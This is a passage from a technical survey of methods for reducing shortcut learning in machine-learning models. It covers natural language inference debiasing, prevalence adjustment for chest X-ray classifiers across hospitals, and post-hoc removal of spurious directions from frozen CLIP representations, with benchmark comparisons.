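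With BERT-base, this raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.6% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.5%. Several older methods in the same comparison reach about 68.5% on HANS but lose around three points on MNLI, so the improvement over them is in preserving ordinary accuracy. On PAWS, the method scored 41.8, well below reweighting's 57.4, although reweighting lost almost six points on ordinary QQP data. Li and colleagues took some of these baseline figures from other papers, and ordinary BERT-base scores anywhere from 56.7% to 65.6% on HANS in the studies above, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

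In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) tested a method for debiasing ELECTRA-small, a network of 14 million parameters, on SNLI. Despite the title, the method reweights examples rather than multiplying two models' probabilities. It gives each example a weight of about 1/*q*^1.5, where *q* is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability. Unlike the reweighting described earlier, it also reduces the weight of examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confidently wrong, which are the most useful ones for unlearning a shortcut.

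The debiased model's accuracy on ordinary data was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. This drop is hard to interpret because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. If it is 45.8%, the debiased model agrees with it about as often as a perfect model would. It can't be 57.7% on the same test set, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree at least 46.8% of the time, which is more than the reported 45.00%.

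Other details call for caution. The paper describes its comparison of different debiasing strengths as simulated. Its example weights differ by a factor of about 9, but the formula gives about 3.5. The evidence of robustness comes from small sets built for the study. On one set of 150 pairs with negation and overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a gain of about six pairs. The paper reports no test on HANS.

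On a single graphics card, training took 3.0 hours with the weights, plus 0.2 hours for the hypothesis-only model, and 3.2 hours without the weights. Debiasing therefore adds almost no time if the developer has to train a model anyway. In Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' experiments, each BERT-base model took about 50 minutes to train on MNLI, and the time for the logistic regression was negligible. Subtraction saves those 50 minutes only if a trained model already exists, and it requires computing the overlap features for every new pair.

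## Chest X-rays: training for invariance or adjusting to each new population

The corrections described so far all try to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues questioned that aim in *Beyond Invariance* (2022). Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. If a disease is more common among men at the hospital that supplied the training data, a network may use signs of sex as evidence of disease, and it will make more errors at a hospital where the disease is more common among women. The developer can train the network to be invariant, so that its accuracy doesn't depend on how sex and disease are linked. Or the developer can let the network use sex and adjust its outputs at each new hospital for how common the disease is among men and women there.

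### Useful information in a shortcut

A doctor interpreting a positive test considers how common the disease is among similar patients. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of patients have the disease, a positive result means an 8% chance of having it. If 20% have it, the chance is 69%. Sun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to X-rays. When an image is ambiguous, the patient's sex can be useful evidence, provided the model uses that hospital's disease rates for each sex. An invariant model gives the image the same probability everywhere, so it can't use this information.

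Disease rates differ between some groups of patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in chest X-ray data had an enlarged heart, although rates were similar for men and women.

Many researchers nevertheless treat invariance as the goal. *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025) counts a chest X-ray model as having avoided the shortcut if it does no worse when the test set reverses the training correlation. This is a sensible test of whether a model relies on the shortcut, but it can't show whether using the same feature, properly adjusted to each population, would have worked better.

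Sun and colleagues acknowledge that law or policy may forbid the use of sex or race in a decision, even if it makes the decision more accurate. And if the quality of diagnosis differs between hospitals, the adjustment can incorporate diagnostic errors as though they were real differences in disease.

### Deriving the correction

The model predicts the disease and the patient's sex together. Each has two values, so the model gives every image *x* four probabilities, one for each group *g*. Let *p_s* denote probabilities in the training population (the source) and *p_t* those in the new population (the target).

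The derivation assumes that images from the same group look the same everywhere. X-rays of men with the disease, for example, must have the same distribution at both hospitals, and only the number of such men may change. Bayes' rule then gives

*p_s*(*g* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *g*) · *p_s*(*g*)

*p_t*(*g* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *g*) · *p_t*(*g*).

The term *p*(*x* | *g*), the probability of the image itself, would be very hard to model, but it is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

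*p_t*(*g* | *x*) ∝ *p_s*(*g* | *x*) · *p_t*(*g*) / *p_s*(*g*).

The developer therefore divides each output by the group's frequency in training, multiplies by its frequency in the new population, and rescales the four results so that they add up to 1. The probability of disease is the sum of the rescaled results for men with the disease and women with the disease.

In an invented example, 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data have the disease. The table shows the same image at two new hospitals. At the balanced hospital, all four combinations of sex and disease status are equally common. At the reversed hospital, 10% of the men and 90% of the women have the disease.

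| Group | Training frequency | Model's output | Output ÷ frequency | Balanced hospital | Reversed hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with disease | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.273 | 0.046 |
| Healthy woman | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.114 | 0.019 |
| Woman with disease | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 0.312 |
| Healthy man | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.409 | 0.623 |
| Probability of disease | | 0.65 | | 0.48 | 0.36 |

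The model gives a probability of 0.70 that the patient is a man, and being a man was strong evidence of disease in the training data. At a hospital with the same frequencies as the training data, the predicted probability of disease stays at 0.65. It falls to 0.48 at the balanced hospital, where sex carries no information about the disease, and to 0.36 at the reversed hospital, where being a man is evidence against it. With a cut-off of 0.5, both adjustments change the diagnosis from positive to negative.

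Someone had to identify the background of every new photo to use Menon and colleagues' separate thresholds. Here, the model's own outputs give the probability that the patient is a man.

### Estimating frequencies without diagnoses

The developer can count the groups in the training data, but the new hospital has only X-rays without diagnoses. Sun and colleagues estimate its frequencies with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. Starting from the training frequencies, the first step corrects the outputs for every image in a batch. The second averages the corrected outputs to get new frequencies. If *π_g* is the current estimate for group *g*, one round replaces it with the average over all images of

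[*p_s*(*g* | *x*) · *π_g* / *p_s*(*g*)] / Σ_*h* [*p_s*(*h* | *x*) · *π_h* / *p_s*(*h*)],

where the sum runs over all groups *h*. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. They approach the frequencies under which the observed images are most probable, and there is only one such solution as long as the images contain enough information to distinguish the groups.

Suppose every image reveals the patient's sex, and the remaining evidence points to the correct diagnosis 80% of the time. Among men, 90% had the disease in training, but only 10% have it at the new hospital. With a large batch, the estimated prevalence among men falls from 90% to 77%, 57%, 41% and 30% in the first four rounds and continues towards 10%.

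Older methods estimate only how common the disease is overall. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes such a workflow for medical images, and it also needs no new diagnoses. But the overall rate can stay the same while the rates within groups change. In *A generalized approach to label shift*, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) give the example of a disease that affects 40% of older and 20% of younger patients in the training data, but 50% and 10% in the new population. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so correcting for it would not change the model's predictions.

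They tested an age-specific correction on tables of measurements from 33,166 intensive-care patients. In one setting, they sampled patients so that 10% of each age group had chronic lung disease in the training data, but 80% of older patients had it in the new population. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without the disease, was 0.52 without correction, 0.64 after correcting for the overall rate and 0.84 after correcting for age-specific rates. When the rate among older patients rose only to 40%, the figures were 0.53, 0.60 and 0.64. Their method makes the same assumption as Sun and colleagues' but takes age from the patient's record instead of inferring it from an image.

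### Why the training changes as well

The derivation works for any model whose probabilities are accurate, including one trained in the ordinary way. But a network that infers the disease mainly from the patient's sex may learn little about the disease itself, and neither adjusting for new frequencies nor fitting a new last layer can add that missing knowledge.

Sun and colleagues therefore train with logit adjustment, which Menon and others proposed in a separate 2021 paper for data with rare classes. The network produces a raw score *f_g* for each group, and the loss uses *f_g* + log *p_s*(*g*). In the invented example, the added term is −0.8 for the two common groups and −3.0 for the two rare ones. Because this term accounts for how common each group is, the network's scores only need to reflect the evidence in the image.

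After training, the scores *f_g* alone give predictions for a population with equal groups. Adding log *p_t*(*g*) to the scores adapts the predictions to a new hospital. This resembles product-of-experts training, with the group frequencies taking the place of the question-only model.

Training encourages the network to learn signs of the disease, and the inference-time correction sets how much the patient's sex counts at a particular hospital. The method divides by the training frequencies only once, so it avoids the double correction that caused problems in natural language inference. However, Sun and colleagues' main comparisons don't include an ordinarily trained network adapted at inference, so it isn't clear how much the balanced training contributes.

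### Coloured digits and chest X-rays

The first experiment used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Sun and colleagues defined one population in which the colour always matches the label and another in which it never does. They mixed the two in steps of 5% to make 21 test populations, and trained the model on a mixture in which the colour matches the label in 95% of images.

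The chest X-ray experiment used the same design with CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the spurious feature was sex. Each test population had 512 X-rays, none from patients in the training data. A separately pretrained X-ray network turned every image into 1,376 numbers, and all methods fitted a linear classifier to these same numbers.

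Sex is easier to predict from these features than effusion. Sun and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Both experiments produced three kinds of curve across the 21 populations:

- With ordinary training, AUC fell steadily as the population moved away from the training data.
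- With invariant training, by group-balanced subsampling or by logit adjustment without adaptation, AUC stayed roughly flat.
- With adaptation, AUC formed a U shape. It touched the invariant models' curve where the groups were balanced and lay above it everywhere else.

As with separate thresholds for land and water backgrounds, the adjustment can't improve the ranking within each sex if the model predicts sex with certainty. But this AUC compares all patients, so raising every woman's score relative to every man's can still improve the AUC.

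The adapted models also had more information than the others. Both they and the invariant models used the sex labels in the training data, but adaptation also used an unlabelled batch of 64 or 512 images from each new population. The larger batch came closer to the result obtained with the true frequencies. When the network was fine-tuned on the X-rays themselves, the methods ranked in the same order, but all had lower AUC.

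These populations are far more extreme than those at most hospitals. At either end of the range, a patient's sex determines the diagnosis, so a model can do very well by using sex as a shortcut. In the training population, the odds of effusion in one sex are about 360 times those in the other. By comparison, the odds ratio for enlarged hearts between Black and White patients is about 1.7. The experiment shows that the method can adjust to a large change in frequencies, but the benefit at a typical new hospital is probably much smaller.

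### Four standard benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also ran tests on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments without creating new populations. In MNLI, the spurious feature is negation, and in CivilComments it is whether a comment concerns a minority group. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy over the test set.

| Data set | Share of largest group, training → test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | Sun and colleagues |
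|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 80.8 / 95.9 | 87.4 / 94.7 | 87.1 / 93.4 | 84.7 / 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 85.8 / 93.2 | 88.0 / 93.1 | 88.9 / 93.5 | 88.4 / 95.2 |
| MNLI | 49% → 49% | 68.6 / 82.7 | 76.8 / 81.2 | 67.9 / 72.2 | 76.3 / 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 68.2 / 88.0 | 79.7 / 84.5 | 76.6 / 79.6 | 79.3 / 85.0 |

The two figures in each cell come from different models, one that Sun and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy and one they tuned for average accuracy. In the last column, only the average figure includes adaptation at inference. The worst-group figure comes from logit adjustment during training alone. The table therefore doesn't show that one adapted model does well on both measures.

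Adaptation beats ordinary training on average accuracy only on Waterbirds, where the test set has far more birds on the unusual background than the training set does. On CelebA and MNLI, the populations hardly change between training and test, and the two methods are about equal. On CivilComments, adaptation scores 3 points lower than ordinary training. The largest group there is even more common in the test set, which favours a network trained mainly on that group.

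Adapting a model to the test population can undo the gains in worst-group accuracy from training. When Sun and colleagues adapted models tuned for this measure, accuracy on blond men in CelebA fell from 84.7% to 51.3%. Blond men are rare in the test set too, so adapting to it makes the model less likely to predict that group. Worst-group accuracy also fell from 76.3% to 63.8% on MNLI and from 79.3% to 74.9% on CivilComments.

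On Waterbirds, it rose from 88.4% to 93.7%, and accuracy improved in all four groups. Moving thresholds alone can't improve accuracy in all four, so part of this gain probably has another cause, such as the recalibration that accompanies adaptation.

A developer who wants equal treatment of rare groups should therefore stop after the balanced training. Adaptation is useful when the goal is instead the best average accuracy in one population.

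### Labels, calibration and a batch of new images

The method needs labels for the spurious feature in the training data. Hospitals routinely record sex, but other shortcuts are harder to label. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A developer adjusting for drains would need to know which training images contain one. Each added feature also multiplies the number of groups. Splitting the images by disease, sex, two age bands and drains already gives 16.

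Sun and colleagues tested how many labels they could do without by training a model on the labelled examples and using it to fill in the missing labels. The validation data kept all their labels. With about 94% of the labels missing, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.2% on CelebA and from 79.3% to 66.6% on CivilComments, but rose by 2 to 3 points on the other two data sets. They report that accuracy "barely drops", which is true of average accuracy in most cases.

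The images must also reveal the feature. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) trained classifiers to predict group membership in eleven combinations of medical data set and attribute, with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986. Near the bottom of this range, the model has little basis for treating the groups differently, so it would gain less from adaptation but also has less opportunity to use the attribute as a shortcut.

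Calibration matters because the derivation treats the model's outputs as true probabilities. Sun and colleagues divide the scores by a constant *T*, add a separate constant *b_g* for each group, and fit these constants on held-out data from the training population. Without this step, AUC on CheXpert was lower and varied more between runs for all methods, and a large gap appeared between adapting with estimated frequencies and adapting with the true ones. Calibration therefore seems to help mainly by improving the estimates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains more formally that, for a miscalibrated model, EM is not a consistent estimator of the new frequencies, so even an unlimited batch doesn't guarantee the right answer.

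A small batch also adds random error, because a group that makes up 5% of patients will have about three images in a batch of 64. Sun and colleagues' version of EM can add a few imaginary images to each group's count to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Better estimators may also help. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) reports consistently better estimates than EM's on two standard image data sets, though neither is medical.

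### When the images change too

The main weakness, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that each group's images look the same everywhere. Hospitals use different scanners and protocols, and their patients' disease may be more or less severe. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) separates such changes from changes in frequency because the two require different corrections.

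*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) shows what can happen when the assumption fails. It tested a standard correction for class frequencies on blood-cell images after a change of scanner, and the correction made results worse in all 18 combinations of new data and cell frequencies. The scanner had changed the features, which adjusting frequencies cannot reverse. The paper's own method, which aligns the features with equal weight for each predicted cell type, improved results in all 18. The frequency correction was a label-only alternative to EM, so the result is a warning about the assumption rather than a direct test of Sun and colleagues' method.

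Hospitals may also define the labels differently. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the new cohort's labelling rules made one cancer subtype impossible to assign. This could be discovered only from the cohort's documentation, not by estimating subtype frequencies from the model's outputs.

Some researchers have tried to relax the assumption. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, extends EM to a class of changes that affect both images and labels, but the result is theoretical. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, update the model on unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital, giving less weight to images whose predicted diseases do not fit the usual combinations. They report consistent improvements over other adaptation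 methods, but their method changes the model's weights, so it is further training rather than inference-time correction.

### Does invariance hold up at new hospitals?

Invariant training also has difficulties at new hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. They compared ordinary training with methods such as group DRO and adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second network can predict the patient's group from the first network's representation. For most diseases, they measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of cases missed.

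At the original hospital, these methods reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not hold at other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. On average, adversarial training still gave the smallest differences at new sites, and models whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group were among the fairest. This is some of the best evidence for invariance, because the hospitals were real and the researchers did not control how the data changed. They did not test adaptation to the new frequencies.

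Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that the answer depends on the kind of invariance. Marginal invariance requires representations to have the same distribution for men and women overall. A model that uses these representations must then predict a disease equally often in both sexes, even if it is more common in one. If 20% of men and 5% of women have the disease, the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 15 percentage points.

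Class-conditional invariance requires the same distribution only among patients with the same diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues prove that it still holds when disease frequencies change, provided each group's images stay the same, whereas marginal invariance generally doesn't. This helps explain the flat curves in Sun and colleagues' experiments, because balanced training is meant to produce class-conditional invariance.

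The proof is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results. The adversarial method that did best in their study aims at marginal invariance, which should create differences in error rates when disease rates differ. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove the demographic information. They suggest that this failure is the likely source of the earlier benefits, which could explain the conflict.

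In other recent work, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining, although they did not test a correction. They evaluated 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant race difference in AUC for any model at either. But with one threshold for everyone, false-alarm rates differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Pretraining on race-balanced data did not change this pattern.

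Sun and colleagues do not aim to equalise false alarms. Their correction raises the predicted risk for a group in which the disease is more common, which can also increase false alarms among that group's healthy patients. Parikh and colleagues show that when disease rates differ between groups, class-conditional invariance is incompatible with calibrated probabilities for each group, except in special cases. Which correction is more reliable therefore depends on whether a hospital wants accurate probabilities for its own patients or equal error rates between groups.

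## Frozen image models: removing shortcuts from finished representations

In the chest X-ray experiments, Sun and colleagues mostly kept the image network fixed and worked with its outputs. Many users of CLIP do the same. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network, pretrained so that a picture and a matching caption get similar representations. To classify birds, a user encodes "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the phrase whose representation has the higher cosine similarity to the image's (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

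*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) points out that fine-tuning CLIP gives up this advantage, since it requires labelled data and a training run. The shortcuts may also come from pretraining images that the user has never seen. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) finds that many web photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, including photos in LAION, a collection used to pretrain some versions of CLIP. Adding a similar watermark to test images raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

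### Deleting a direction

Projection removes a shortcut without changing the network. The user names the two values of the shortcut in words, such as "water background" and "land background", encodes both phrases, and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is a direction *v* in the space of representations. The user then deletes whatever part of an image's representation *x* lies along it:

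*x* − (*x·v* / *v·v*) *v*.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a landbird over water. Let *W* be a direction that points towards water and away from land, and *L* one that points towards landbirds and away from waterbirds. Suppose the photo's representation is 0.7*W* + 0.3*L*. The shortcut also affects CLIP's representations of the class names, so "waterbird" is 0.4*W* − 0.6*L* and "landbird" is −0.4*W* + 0.6*L*. The photo scores 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it as a waterbird.

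Deleting *W* exactly would leave 0.3*L* and give the right answer. A direction obtained from text is less precise. If it is 0.9*W* + 0.1*L*, the deletion leaves −0.02*W* + 0.22*L*. "Landbird" now scores higher, 0.14 to −0.14, but the deletion has also removed about a quarter of the evidence about the bird. Unlike separate thresholds, this method doesn't require anyone to identify the background of each new photo, because the same deletion applies to every image.

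Adila and colleagues' RoboShot gets the phrases by asking a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. It also asks for the true differences and strengthens the corresponding directions. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy for one CLIP model from 27.9% to 54.4%. With ALIGN, a similar image and text model, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

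The choice of language model matters too. Adila and colleagues obtained the 54.4% result with ChatGPT. They reported that weaker language models still improved on uncorrected CLIP, but in their tests of three such models on four data sets, worst-group accuracy rose in six cases, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

### What each method needs to know

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, replaced the single deletion with learned functions of the image and text representations. If *Z_I* and *Z_T* are the new representations, *Y* the label and *S* the shortcut, the method maximises

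Dep(*Z_I*, *Y*) − *τ_I* Dep(*Z_I*, *S*) + Dep(*Z_T*, *Y*) − *τ_T* Dep(*Z_T*, *S*) + *τ_z* Dep(*Z_I*, *Z_T*),

where Dep measures statistical dependence, including non-linear dependence, and the constants *τ* set the strength of each term. The last term keeps images aligned with their descriptions. The user has to name the shortcut, but CLIP's own zero-shot predictions supply its value for each training image. They can also supply the class labels if the user has none.

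*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods with three newer ones. PRISM (2025) generates descriptions of scenes in which the class and the shortcut vary independently. It then learns a projection that makes descriptions indistinguishable if they differ only in the shortcut. PRISM-mini skips the learning and deletes the shortcut's directions. SEM (2026) splits CLIP's representations into many sparse components and suppresses those that respond to general captions but not specifically to the class.

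| Method | Who names the shortcut | What else it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | a language model, from the task description | nothing | image representations |
| FairerCLIP | the user | training images, and validation images with group labels | image and text representations |
| PRISM | a language model, from the class names | generated scene descriptions | image representations |
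| PRISM-mini | a language model, from the class names | nothing | image representations |
| SEM (version tested) | nobody | 328 neutral captions and ten paraphrases of each class name | text representations |

FairerCLIP fits its functions to a set of images, so it is closer to last-layer retraining than to a pure inference-time correction. With class labels, it reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while last-layer retraining on the same CLIP features reached at most 66.5%. But Dehdashtian and colleagues gave both methods CLIP's predictions of the background instead of true group labels, so the comparison doesn't show how last-layer retraining would do with the accurate labels it had in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. On CelebA with a smaller version of CLIP, last-layer retraining did better even with predicted labels, reaching 89.9% against FairerCLIP's 81.5%.

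### One shortcut

Mertia and colleagues tested every method on the same frozen CLIP model and images, and tuned each competing method's settings. They classified the images with a cosine rule and a linear rule. The cosine rule is CLIP's zero-shot procedure, which compares images with class names. The linear rule uses a new linear classifier, fitted to the corrected features with the class labels of the skewed training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on BFFHQ, a set of face images classified by age, in which the shortcut is a demographic attribute. Only 0.5% of the BFFHQ training images are conflicting examples, in which the shortcut contradicts the label.

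| Correction | BFFHQ, cosine | BFFHQ, linear | Waterbirds, cosine | Waterbirds, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 78.0% | 39.6% | 73.7% |
| RoboShot | 2.8% | 56.0% | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| FairerCLIP | 38.0% | 42.4% | 77.4% | 60.9% |
| PRISM | 87.6% | 83.2% | 67.9% | 64.8% |
| PRISM-mini | 39.2% | 57.2% | 53.4% | 70.6% |
| SEM | 88.4% | same as none | 52.3% | same as none |

PRISM and SEM show that text-based correction can work very well. Both raise worst-group accuracy on BFFHQ by about 50 points with the cosine rule, without labelled images.

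For a user who does have labelled images, the gain is much smaller, because a plain linear classifier on uncorrected features already scores 78.0%. PRISM's score stays at 87.6% however many conflicting examples the training set contains, because the method doesn't use them. The plain linear classifier matches that score when 2% of the training images are conflicting and reaches 92.0% when 5% are, so even skewed training images can help more than knowing the shortcut's name. On Waterbirds, none of the corrections improves the linear classifier.

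### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and BFFHQ each contain one deliberate shortcut, but real photographs may contain several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this. They pasted cars onto urban or rural scenes and added an object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of photos, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 photos out of 8,000. The validation and test sets are balanced.

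The cow and camel example shows why removing one of two shortcuts can backfire. Suppose a fence appears in 95% of the cow photos and 5% of the camel photos, whatever the background. If *f* is +1 with a fence and −1 without one, the best-fitting score becomes 2.9*b* + 2.9*f* + 2.0*s*. For cows on grass with no fence, the background and fence terms cancel out, so the prediction depends only on the animal's shape and is right 88% of the time. Once the developer deletes the background term, the fence term keeps its weight and outweighs the shape term, so the model gets all of these cows wrong.

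Li and colleagues found this pattern in training-time methods in 2022. They trained ResNet-50 networks with labels for one or both shortcuts. The first column of figures below gives accuracy when the groups appear in the same proportions as in training. The other columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both are unusual for the car.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Training proportions | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
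|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none in training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
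| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

When the training labels cover only one shortcut and the other is misleading, every method loses more accuracy than ordinary training does. The subsampling results fit the fence example closely. After balancing by background, the loss is almost the same whether only the object is unusual or both the object and the background are, as one would expect if the background no longer matters.

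Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the second shortcut, which fits the errors, but the model may not have given that shortcut more weight. A partial correction can still be worthwhile. When both shortcuts were misleading, subsampling by background raised accuracy from about 28% under ordinary training to about 57%, while subsampling by object raised it only to about 31%.

Labels for both shortcuts allowed the training-time methods to reduce both, but with drawbacks. Subsampling kept just 80 photos, ten for each of the eight groups, and its accuracy with the groups in their training proportions fell to 71.1%. Last-layer retraining and group DRO nearly tied on Waterbirds, but on this data set last-layer retraining still lost 45 points when both shortcuts were misleading, compared with 16 for group DRO.

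Methods that infer the groups face another difficulty, because a network may learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation photos and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The results of Just Train Twice therefore depended on when the first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass reduced the loss from unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised the loss from unusual objects to 13.3. Stopping after two passes gave losses of 23.3 points from unusual backgrounds and 5.3 from unusual objects.

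Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, needs no shortcut labels, but the developer must know what kinds of shortcut exist. The developer creates edited training photos by swapping backgrounds or objects between classes, and fits a separate last layer to each type of edit. For each new photo, another small classifier decides how much weight each layer gets. Accuracy was 96.7% when shortcuts appeared in the same proportions as in training, and 5.9 points lower when both shortcuts were unusual. This is a good result, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edits covers only some of them. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for several shortcuts, leaves open the effects of their interactions.

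### Projection on UrbanCars

Mertia and colleagues tested the same problem on frozen CLIP features in 2026. The table gives accuracy on UrbanCars for the worst group in which both shortcuts contradict the class. The test set has 500 photos in eight groups, so each photo changes its group's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

| Correction | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 38.71% |
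| RoboShot | 0.00% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | 1.61% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 30.65% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.45% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts named | 9.68% | 20.97% |
| FairerCLIP | 58.06% | 8.06% |
| SEM | 61.29% | same as none |

A user with labelled photos would do better to fit a plain linear classifier directly than to apply RoboShot, PRISM or PRISM-mini first. Applying these methods lowers overall accuracy as well as robustness.

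FairerCLIP and SEM do much better with the cosine rule, and both beat the uncorrected linear classifier. FairerCLIP's accuracy drops from 58% to 8% when a linear classifier replaces the cosine rule. So whether correction does more harm than good depends partly on the classifier. The linear classifier learns from photos in which both shortcuts still predict the class, so it may rely on any remaining traces of them. Mendelson and Belinkov's probes suggested the same risk for language models.

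Part of the problem is that a language model can't easily infer the shortcuts. It may associate trucks with country roads, but it can't tell from the class names that someone has pasted a fire hydrant beside the sedans. Mertia and colleagues therefore wrote descriptions of the true shortcuts and gave them to PRISM and PRISM-mini. Both improved, but neither reached 38.7% with either rule.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap inside CLIP. The text directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean no overlap. If a developer deletes only the background direction, about 81% of the length of the object direction remains, and the classifier can rely on that instead. They call this "a likely reason", but it is probably incomplete, because an exact projection can delete two directions together however much they overlap. A direction obtained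 from text may instead miss part of the shortcut as it appears in images, as in the landbird example.

The class names may be another cause. "Urban car" and "country car" are odd names for body types, and the words "urban" and "country" also describe the backgrounds. Removing the difference between urban and country scenes could easily remove much of what CLIP associates with the classes. With the cosine rule, uncorrected CLIP scores exactly 50% overall, the same as chance, so the names don't describe the cars well. PRISM might do better with two shortcuts if the classes had more natural names, but Mertia and colleagues did not test this.

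### A map learned from similar images

Mertia and colleagues' own method uses pairs of training photos instead of text. It looks for photos from different classes that CLIP represents as very similar. Of the 16 million pairs of photos from different classes in UrbanCars, 18.1% share a background type, an object type or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. So when CLIP represents a sedan and a truck as very similar, the reason is usually a shortcut, such as a shared background or object type.

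The method then learns a matrix *W* that multiplies every image representation. If *s_ij* is the cosine similarity of photos *i* and *j* after this step, the loss is

*L* = average of max(0, *s_ij* − *m_push*) + average of max(0, *m_pull* − *s_ij*).

The first average covers similar pairs from different classes and pushes them apart until their similarity falls to *m_push*. The second covers dissimilar pairs from the same class and pulls them together until their similarity reaches *m_pull*. In a single run with the linear rule, accuracy in the worst group with both shortcuts misleading was 48.4% with pushing alone, 6.5% with pulling alone and 83.9% with the two combined.

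The method averaged 81.2% over three runs with both the cosine and linear rules. It also did best on Waterbirds under both rules, at 82.0% and 80.0%. On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting examples, it scored 88.0% with the cosine rule, about the same as PRISM and SEM.

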